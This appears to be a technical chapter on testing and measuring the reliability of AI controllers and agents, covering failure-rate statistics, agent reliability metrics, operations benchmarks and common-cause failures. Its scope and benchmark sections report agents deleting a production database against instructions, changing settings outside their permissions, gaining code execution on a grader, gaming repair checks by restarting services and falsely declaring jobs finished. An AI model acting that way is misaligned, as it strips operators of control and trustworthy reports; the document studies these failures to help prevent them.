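A controller that runs all day has no separate trials, so engineers count operating hours instead. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the loosest limit of SIL 1 for continuous use, therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one unit 34 years, or fifty units running at the same time 250 days (6,000 hours each).

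The shortcut assumes that the fifty units run the same version under the intended conditions of use, and that someone would notice every dangerous failure. It also assumes that the failure rate does not change with age. Running fifty controllers for 250 days does not show how they will perform in their second summer, when filters have clogged and sensors have drifted.

The most doubtful assumption is that results from different units are independent. Fifty copies of a learned controller contain the same flaws. If they are all in one building, they also go through the same heatwave, and their fifty results may provide little more evidence than one. Copies spread across different climates can provide better evidence than one long run, because they are exposed to a wider range of conditions than a single unit would be in the same number of hours.

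Road tests of self-driving cars show that real failures can be far from independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 times that cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. Monthly counts for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as independent events would, but the variance was twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. After the analysis accounted for this extra variance, a slight apparent improvement in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from chance.

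### Where proof by testing runs out

A failure-rate target ten times stricter needs ten times as much testing. A SIL 4 function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and showing this takes 300 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That is 34,000 years on one unit, or more than three years on ten thousand units. A program may well be that reliable, but testing alone cannot show it. Butler and Finelli described this limit for life-critical real-time software in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini described it for ultra-high reliability in the same year.

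A failure-free record supports only limited confidence in future reliability. If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, then after *T* hours without a failure, the assessor's probability of a further *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After one failure-free year, the probability of a second is therefore only 50%.

Few AI systems in drug plants or data centres will have a SIL 4 target, but the required testing is hard to complete even at SIL 2. At the loosest limit of SIL 2, a continuously running controller needs 3 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take fifty units nearly seven years. Its developers are unlikely to leave it unchanged for that long.

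One reply is that the trials need not supply all the evidence. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials, then updates those probabilities with the results. Suppose design reviews and evidence from similar systems justify a 90% probability that a system fails 1 time in 1,000 and a 10% probability that it fails 1 time in 100. After 83 trials without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls to 5%, whereas the calculation without prior evidence required 3,000 trials.

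The reduction in trials comes entirely from the prior. If the assessor's pessimistic case is a failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100, the same conclusion takes about 750 trials, because a run without failures distinguishes less well between the two cases. An assessor who considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely saves exactly one trial. Bayesian methods do have the advantage of including doubts explicitly in the calculation. The 2022 paper *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* extends this to doubts about whether the trials were independent, as its title indicates.

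Good prior evidence is harder to find for a learned model than for conventional software, but engineers can use simulations and the model's record at other sites. IEC's 2003 text allowed evidence from earlier use only if the component had performed in similar operating profiles and physical environments, and the volume of experience also counted. It also barred logic controllers that used AI from qualifying this way for SIL 2. Genorma's catalogue entry for *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised annex on "proven in use" evidence among the changes in the third edition of IEC 61508.

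*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a 2014 overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that such methods will not suit every piece of software, but that where they do, not using them could mean missing chances to reduce risk.

The other response is to require less reliability from the AI component. Suppose a company will tolerate a dangerous overheating once in 400 years. If only the learned controller prevents overheating, the company needs 1,200 unit-years without a dangerous failure, or 24 years on fifty units. Suppose it then adds an over-temperature trip that works whatever the controller does and fails 1 time in 200 when needed, which is within SIL 2. The company can now tolerate a dangerous controller failure once in two years. Showing that takes 6 failure-free unit-years, or 44 days on fifty units, though the company would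 be wise to include some hot weather. The trip is simple enough for engineers to establish its reliability from component data and regular tests.

For most physical equipment, this is the more convincing reply because it requires less trust in the model. However, the trip must be truly separate. If both devices read the same faulty temperature sensor, they fail together, so their failure rates cannot be multiplied. The harm must also be one that a simple device can detect, which rules out cases such as an agent leaving a crucial deviation record out of an investigation.

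### Making trials resemble operation

A system's failure rate is an average over the cases it handles, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. For example, an ordering agent might fail on 1 in 10,000 routine orders and 1 in 50 rush orders. If 10% of real orders are rush orders, it fails on about 1 order in 480. If only 1% of test orders are rush orders, it fails on about 1 test order in 3,300. It then has a 41% chance of completing 3,000 test orders without a failure, which would support a claim of "better than 1 in 1,000" even though its failure rate in service is about twice that. If the test used the real mix of orders, the chance would be about 0.2%.

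Engineers need an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input the system will receive and how often each occurs. They can draw trials at random from that profile, or test each kind separately and weight the results by frequency. Deliberately difficult tests, with corrupted data or failing tools, are better at finding faults, but their raw failure rate does not describe normal service. Running the same 300 cases ten times does not give 3,000 independent trials, and if the model is fixed and its output is deterministic, the nine repeats add no information.

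Reviewers also have to recognise each failure. If they miss one in five at random, the test needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. If they miss every failure of a certain kind, no number of trials will reveal it. This can happen when the specification is wrong, because reviewers who judge the system against it will accept behaviour that follows its errors. IEC's overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which found that specification was the primary cause of 44%. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) argues that only testing validates people's understanding of the real world, including human operators. This is a reason to run some trials on site, with the staff who will use the system.

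### What an update does to the evidence

Failure-free trials are evidence only for the version tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* applies this to the whole configuration. Whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, engineers should document the change and retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Conventional control systems carry a similar risk, since changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the 34 incidents.

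Products that change often may be replaced before they complete enough trials. An ordering agent that places 50 orders a day needs 60 days to accumulate 3,000 trials. If its supplier replaces the underlying model every three months, two-thirds of each version's life passes before there is enough evidence to justify its use. With monthly updates, no version reaches 3,000 trials.

For a fixed model, replaying recorded inputs can remove much of the work of retesting an update. Engineers run the 3,000 original cases through the new version, and people need to judge only the outputs that differ. If there are no new failures, the claim holds for the new version, provided that the cases still resemble operation and nobody used them to build the update. A recording can't show how a plant would have responded to a different command from a learned controller, or what an agent would have encountered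 after a different sequence of tool calls. Learned controllers and agents therefore need fresh runs, in a realistic simulator or in service under closer supervision. A company that cannot repeat those runs for every release should keep the version it has tested.

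## Measuring how reliably an agent performs

Developers usually report an agent's performance as an average success rate over a set of test tasks, which doesn't show which kinds of task it fails or how serious the failures are. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of server-configuration requests correctly. One fails at every certificate renewal and succeeds at everything else, while the other fails at one in ten requests of every kind. An operator can use the first agent safely by giving certificate renewals to a person, but can't make the second safe this way because it could fail at any request. The average also counts misnaming a folder the same as deleting a database.

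*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that separate such cases. The group, at Princeton University, compared practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control and sorted the measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The twelve don't include a classical failure rate, which the group argues nobody can yet calculate for a general-purpose agent because its failures, mix of requests and operating conditions are all undefined. That objection is weaker for an agent that only reorders vial stoppers, since a firm can write down what it will face. For a narrow agent, the new measures therefore supplement the failure-rate target.

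### Running the same task several times

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. Testers run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeeded, and average the following quantity over all tasks:

(2*p* − 1)²

The agent that fails one time in ten at everything has an outcome consistency of 0.8², or 0.64, while the agent that fails only at certificate renewals scores 1. At 50% success the score is zero. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded in only 16.7% of runs but had better outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen agents.

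The group ran each task five times, which is few enough to inflate an agent's score. On average over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% will score 0.20 instead of zero, and one with a rate of 90% will score 0.71. The group chose to describe the runs it observed, but an approver cares about future runs and should fund more repetitions. Anyone quoting the study should use the final version, because the preprint's formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, a mistake that four readers pointed out.

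Operators may find it easier to think about the chance of several successes in a row. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. For a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. Developers sometimes publish the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which is much higher. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 99.6%, while the chance of eight successes is 0.4%. The higher figure is useful when someone can inspect eight drafts and keep the best one, but it is irrelevant when every run changes a live system.

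Two other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. If two runs contain the same four different actions with the middle two swapped, they score 1 for frequency and 0.5 for order. Order can matter a great deal, as with a chiller that must not start before its pump, but a varying order may also mean that the agent is adapting sensibly. A further measure covers how much cost and time vary between runs. An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean would score e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give outcomes, actions and resources equal weight in the consistency score.

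### Changed conditions and stated confidence

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers changed conditions in three ways. They had a language model reword each task five times, imitating real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They altered data formats, for example by renaming fields or turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's calls to other software.

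The fault test is easier than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults survive all three retries, so the agent has to cope with a lasting fault in about 2% of calls. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent could handle a stock database that stays down for half an hour. Because the score is a ratio, a weak agent can also score well, and the agent with 16.7% accuracy got a perfect 1.00 for faults.

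To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration is high if the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reported 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork. The Brier score combines the two:

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

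where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only the Brier score counts towards the overall reliability score, and it can mislead. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.91, although its confidence never singles out a failure. An equally uninformative agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% gets 0.75. Higher accuracy can therefore raise the predictability score without any improvement in the agent's warnings. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a person should look at discrimination, and should also hold back the agent's action until the confidence figure arrives.

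### Why safety is not in the overall score

For safety, a language model read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding more than a customer had paid. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. Their reason is that an average conceals rare disasters, and an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

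The arithmetic supports them. If such an agent, with a safety score of 0.99, averaged 0.80 on the other three dimensions, adding safety as a fourth equal part would raise its total to 0.85. On the published figures, the same change would raise the totals of all 15 agents, including one that broke a rule in about a third of its tasks.

Leaving safety out only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. One catastrophe in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, the same as four minor violations. An approver needs the number of violations at each level of severity, with a separate limit for the worst. An approver also needs far more runs than the study had. Its customer-service test ran 26 tasks five times each, 130 runs in all. An agent that commits a grave violation once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of committing none in 130.

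### What the study found in 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. The researchers excluded 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, leaving 26. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where the settings allowed.

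| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Still low, with little progress; small models often match or beat large ones |
| Same actions on repeated runs | Similar mix of actions, but in varying order |
| Faults and changed formats | Most models near the maximum |
| Reworded tasks | Large differences between models, with pronounced drops for several on GAIA |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models, especially Claude |
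| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Results on one kind of task also poorly predicted results on the other. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

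The group's main conclusion is that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, but this result is partly due to how reliability is scored. The top-ranked agent has 74.6% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.87, while the bottom one has 16.7% and 0.69. The gap in reliability looks small because an agent that fails at almost everything still scores high on consistency and robustness. The individual measures are better evidence. No agent scored above 0.75 for discrimination, and the most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

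Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a highly capable model's reliability needs to be measured separately unless its accuracy is perfect. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as the two configuration agents do.

Neither of the study's benchmarks involves equipment, stock or servers, and each model was tested with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers also had to close loopholes in GAIA that let agents find the correct answers in a file or on public websites. The newest model tested is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the results do not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models may or may not be more consistent.

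### Benchmarks based on operations work

Several benchmarks come closer to the work of a cloud-operations agent. They run an application on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, then break something and ask the agent to repair it. The results depend heavily on what counts as a repair. AIOpsLab (2025) passes an agent if every service is up afterwards, while ITBench (2025) passes it if the alert has cleared. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting everything repeatedly, which clears the alert without fixing the defect.

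Clark and colleagues built 90 problems with stricter checks. The agent must name the cause, then remove the fault and restore the system to health. A language model marks the agent's diagnosis against a checklist. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) adds further checks after the agent finishes. Its software keeps sending traffic to the application for three minutes, and restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed nothing off limits. *InfraBench* (2026) similarly considers the state in which an agent leaves the system.

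| Benchmark | Repair problems | Requirement for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench | 34 reused in SREGym | Correct diagnosis and a healthy system (SREGym's rules) | 63.7% |
| SREGym | 90 | The same | 60.7% |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Healthy under load, lasting repair, nothing off limits changed | 64–65% |

These percentages do not show a trend, because the tasks and models differ. Clark and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Fu and colleagues tested ten newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its score comes from about 60 runs and could easily be a dozen points too high or too low. No frontier model scored above 50% on ITBench-AA, a separate diagnosis test derived from ITBench, when it launched in 2026.

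Agents scored much lower on unfamiliar faults. In SREGym's runs without added disturbances, the best agent scored 28.2% on 13 problems of kinds absent from the older benchmarks. In one of these problems, disk reads failed intermittently. Clark and colleagues describe two agents' runs on it. Both agents blamed the application's code every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. Minor unrelated disturbances, which are normal in a real data centre, cut the best overall score from 60.7% to 53.7%. Agents also fixed between 22% and 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, which restores the service but leaves engineers with a false explanation of the failure.

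In 1,638 Incident-Arena runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes and spoiled its own repair. More reasoning helped only slightly. Among models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled. A practical remedy may be to let separate software decide when the service is healthy and then withdraw the agent's permission to make changes.

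Incident-Arena's figures call for some caution. A company, Abundant AI, led the work, and the reported results are slightly inconsistent. The 1,948 failures in 3,000 runs imply a pass rate of 35%, but the scores for individual models average 38%. Incident-Arena also uses tasks chosen to expose weaknesses in the best models, so its 65% failure rate does not predict how often agents would fail at routine work. A comparison with people doing the same tasks is more informative. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench (2026), in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

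### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons measure task difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours.

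Demanding 80% success instead of 50% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five. An operator who needs 99.9% cannot work out from either figure how short the tasks would have to be. If success followed the same S-shaped curve, with horizons of exactly 16 and 3 hours, the 99.9% horizon would be about 14 seconds. This estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the success rates it was based on. The true horizon could be several minutes, or it might not exist, because the model might fail more than once in 1,000 attempts however short the task. At that level, badly worded tasks and marking errors could also outnumber the model's own failures. Only trials on the operator's own tasks can establish whether the model reaches 99.9%, and about 3,000 would be needed even if none failed.

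A time horizon also leaves out the consequences of a failure. Stopping halfway through a server migration and reporting the problem counts as one failure, the same as finishing the migration by erasing the backups.

### Staying within authorised scope

An agent can complete its task and still do something nobody authorised, such as restoring a slow service by changing another team's database setting. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats such conduct as a separate level of failure from technical faults and lapses in the agent's own checking. Telling an agent its limits is not enough to prevent it. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

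Some of the best figures on how often this happens come from Incident-Arena, where the agent changed a setting outside its permissions in 448 of the 3,000 runs, or about 15%. In 261 of these, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Such changes appeared in a quarter to a third of the failures of five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but in only about a tenth of the failures of three of OpenAI's four models. In an earlier version of one task, an agent gained the ability to run code on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ji and colleagues, in which coding agents given incomplete instructions overstepped a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

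Developers have begun to make staying within scope a condition for release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A higher success rate could not have made up for this, because operators who set limits on an agent rely on the agent to stay within them or on the software around it to enforce them.

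Measuring scope adherence requires a log of every action the agent attempts, including those the surrounding software blocks. Blocked attempts do no harm, but they show what the agent would do if the block were misconfigured. The operator should count violations in all runs, including successful ones, and report them separately from the success rate. The tests should also include cases where the correct response is to stop and report, either because the agent has no authorised way to finish or because nothing is wrong. Incident-Arena has no cases where nothing is wrong, so its results cannot show how often an agent would try to repair a healthy system.

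Even after a clean record in such tests, software outside the agent still has to enforce its limits.

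## How the number of steps, actions and sites changes the reliability problem

An agent that passes its tests on single tasks may later run hundred-step jobs thousands of times a day at fifty sites. The consequences of its failures can then change greatly, even if its failure rate per step stays the same.

### Longer jobs

If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37%. To complete 99% of its 100-step jobs, an agent would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

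This rule assumes that one wrong step ruins the job. An error need not ruin the job if something checks each step and the agent can try again. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and a repeated step has the same 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time.

Retrying can itself cause harm. If an agent orders vial stoppers and the network loses the supplier's confirmation, a second attempt doubles the order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a unique key that let the receiving system discard repeats. But a language model writes each request afresh, so a key computed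 from the wording may not match the second time. It is safer for the surrounding software to assign the key before the agent writes anything.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's errors are independent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The paper describes its evidence as only suggestive.

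Later studies mostly found that errors lead to more errors. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of that gap, since they cause both the failed edit and later failures. More convincing evidence comes from comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task, where an unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, although later steps may simply be harder.

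*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether models do worse on long tasks than independence predicts. One model completed 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33.0% predicted from its record on short ones. But the average over all ten models was 50.5% on long tasks, well above the 34% that the same formula predicts from their 76.3% average on short ones. The second comparison is rough because it averages very different models. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), treats independence as a useful baseline and describes actual outcomes as divided between runs that go well and runs that go badly wrong.

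Clustering errors can raise the share of jobs that have none. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes an average of one error per 100-step job. If errors occur independently, 37% of jobs have none. If every job with errors has ten, 90% of jobs have none and the rest go badly wrong. An approver therefore can't calculate the success rate of long jobs from the success rate of single steps, and has to test jobs at their full length.

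Reliability also depends on how often the agent recovers from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. About one run in ten gets through 100 steps without irreversible failure if the agent never corrects its errors, compared with about six in ten if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error.

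Real agents often miss the chance to recover. The same researchers studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover, and a language model annotated the runs. Still, the results are a good reason to check an agent's beliefs against the stock database or the valve position instead of relying on the agent's own report.

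### More actions per day

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right fails ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. A kind of failure that affects one action in a million will probably not appear in tests before release, but in service it will occur about every 100 days.

At this volume a company needs staff who receive failure reports every day, sort them by severity, repair the damage and look for common causes, because it can't treat each failure as an exception and improvise a response. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends an established method for this, the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The records must include the number of actions as well as the failures.

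The number of failures varies from day to day even when nothing has changed. If failures are independent and average ten a day, 20 or more will occur by chance on only about one day a year, so a day with 20 deserves an investigation. The count alone is not enough, because if one failure in 1,000 is grave, the company will have a grave one about every 100 days, and the total for that day may be normal.

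### One model at fifty plants

Suppose a controller has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops production at a plant. A company with fifty plants should expect half a plant stoppage a year on average, whether the faults are local or shared. If they are local, the chance that three or more plants stop in the same year is about 1.4%. If every fault is in the shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that all fifty stop. The company could cover one stopped plant from stock and spare capacity, but not fifty. In practice it will have both local faults, such as a stuck valve, and shared ones, such as a model that misreads a unit of measure. Ordering agents that react identically to the same forecast can also amplify swings in demand.

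Engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly separate units a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model divides each unit's failure probability *Q* into a shared part, β*Q*, and an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*. For *n* redundant units:

chance that all fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

If four units each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, all four fail together 1 time in 100 million. If 10% of failures are shared, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Shared failures cause nearly all of that risk, so adding units beyond two barely helps, since two would already fail together only about 1 time in 925. Reducing the shared fraction, β, from 10% to 1% would make all four failing together about ten times less likely.

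The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit or none, and β is hard to know for AI systems. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, therefore tried a range of values. They had three language models read official web pages on nine chemicals and extract the hazard statements, with a majority vote deciding the answer. The program that counts the votes can also fail:

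system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*) × chance that at least two models fail

where *v* is the voter's failure probability. If the voter fails 5% of the time, the system fails at least that often, however many models vote. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, while the vote made one. Nine chemicals are too few to establish which arrangement is better, but the result gives no support to the idea that adding models automatically adds reliability.

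### Would a second supplier help?

One possible way to reduce β is to buy the second model from another company. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* on 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, scored by fixed rules. When two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. When the second agent used another supplier's model, both failed on 79% of such tasks.

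Using models from different suppliers reduced joint failures only slightly. The two copies of the same model failed together on 36.3% of tasks, and the models from different suppliers on 33.1%. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 14%. Using a different model weakened the association between failures, but choosing one from another supplier did not consistently weaken it further. An error by the first agent could affect the second, which explains some of the overlap, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when the agents worked separately. All the models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the figures may not apply to a pair that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

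*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This is dangerous for any procedure that accepts an action when two models agree, because it won't catch an error they share.

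In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems and 7.9% of coding problems. No vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems. The models all failed on only 17 mathematics problems, and a few of those may have had wrong answer keys. Even so, if the models failed independently, all 67 would almost never fail on the same problem.

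Adding a model from a second supplier helps, but multiplying the two failure rates understates how often both models fail together. If each model fails 1 time in 100, and the second fails on half of the cases where the first does, both fail 1 time in 200, not 1 in 10,000. A company can measure this overlap by running both models on the same cases with known answers. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 100 failures of the first model, and so about 10,000 cases. A weighing scale or an engineer's range check is likely to share fewer faults with a language model than a second language model would.

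### One faulty change everywhere: CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update contained pattern-matching rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as separate from the product's AI. Although this was not an AI failure, it shows what happens when one change reaches every site before anyone has seen it run.

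The rules could refer to 21 values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test case and every earlier rule of this type had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st place. The program that checked new rules before release also expected 21 values, so it passed a rule that needed the 21st. Customers' computers then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

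CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists earlier successful releases among the company's reasons for trusting the faulty release. Four rules of the same type had run without trouble since the spring, but none had used the 21st value, so however long they ran, they could not have shown whether it would work.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, so staff had to fix each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Because they measured from outside, a few of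 the disruptions may have had other causes. Most of the hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither safeguard covered the rules. It has since started releasing rules in stages too, beginning with a small group of machines (a canary release). If the faulty rule had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, and the crashes had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A company running the same agent at fifty plants should look for a similar gap in its own safeguards, because a new prompt, a changed document index or a supplier's update to a hosted model can alter the agent at every plant without a new software version.

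### Who reviews 10,000 actions?

Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at two minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours without a break. If ten of those actions are wrong, each reviewer would find an error about once every four days, which makes it hard to stay alert. Extra care may not solve this. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a fault.

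The table compares full review with three alternatives. It assumes that ten errors occur each day and that reviewers recognise every error they see. It also assumes that the riskiest 5% of actions contain eight of the ten errors, and that automated checks catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 1% of sound actions. A real company would have to measure the figures for the riskiest actions and the automated checks.

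| Method | Reviewers needed | Errors found out of ten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 42 | 10, fewer as attention falls | Cost and fatigue |
| Random 5% sample | 2 | 0.5 on average | Misses nearly all errors |
| Riskiest 5% | 2 | 8 | Misses errors in actions thought safe |
| Automated checks on everything | Less than 1, for the alerts | 9 | Misses errors nobody wrote a check for |

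Random sampling measures the error rate but offers little protection, because a new kind of error that occurs once a day would take 20 days on average to appear in the sample. However, random sampling requires no theory about where errors occur, so it can reveal errors that the other methods miss.

Risk-based review depends on how well the company ranks the actions. The Princeton study showed that the agent's own confidence is a poor basis for ranking. The value of an order, the type of material or the difficulty of reversing the action is a better one. Small differences between systems can also change the workload considerably. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. At 10,000 actions a day, the first system would need 16 reviewers and the second 12.

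Of these methods, only automated checks can cover every action before it takes effect at this volume. They suit errors that someone can define, such as an order above a spending cap or a set-point outside its range. They can still miss errors, as CrowdStrike's checking program did because it contained the same wrong assumption as the rules it was checking. A language model can check against vaguer criteria, but using one brings back the problem of correlated errors.

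A company could sensibly run automated checks on every action and have people review the riskiest few hundred, plus about 100 chosen at random from the rest. The review would take two or three people. This arrangement is acceptable only if the company can tolerate or reverse the errors that get through, so any action that could cause irreversible harm needs individual approval or a physical safeguard, whatever the volume.

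### What scale offers in return

A company can notice a change in its agent's error rate sooner if the agent takes more actions. If the error rate doubles, a company with 10,000 actions a day will have about 20 errors a day instead of 10, which is noticeable almost at once. A company with 100 actions a day would need 100 days to collect the same evidence. The advantage disappears if nobody detects the errors, which is another reason to pay for checks on a random sample of actions.

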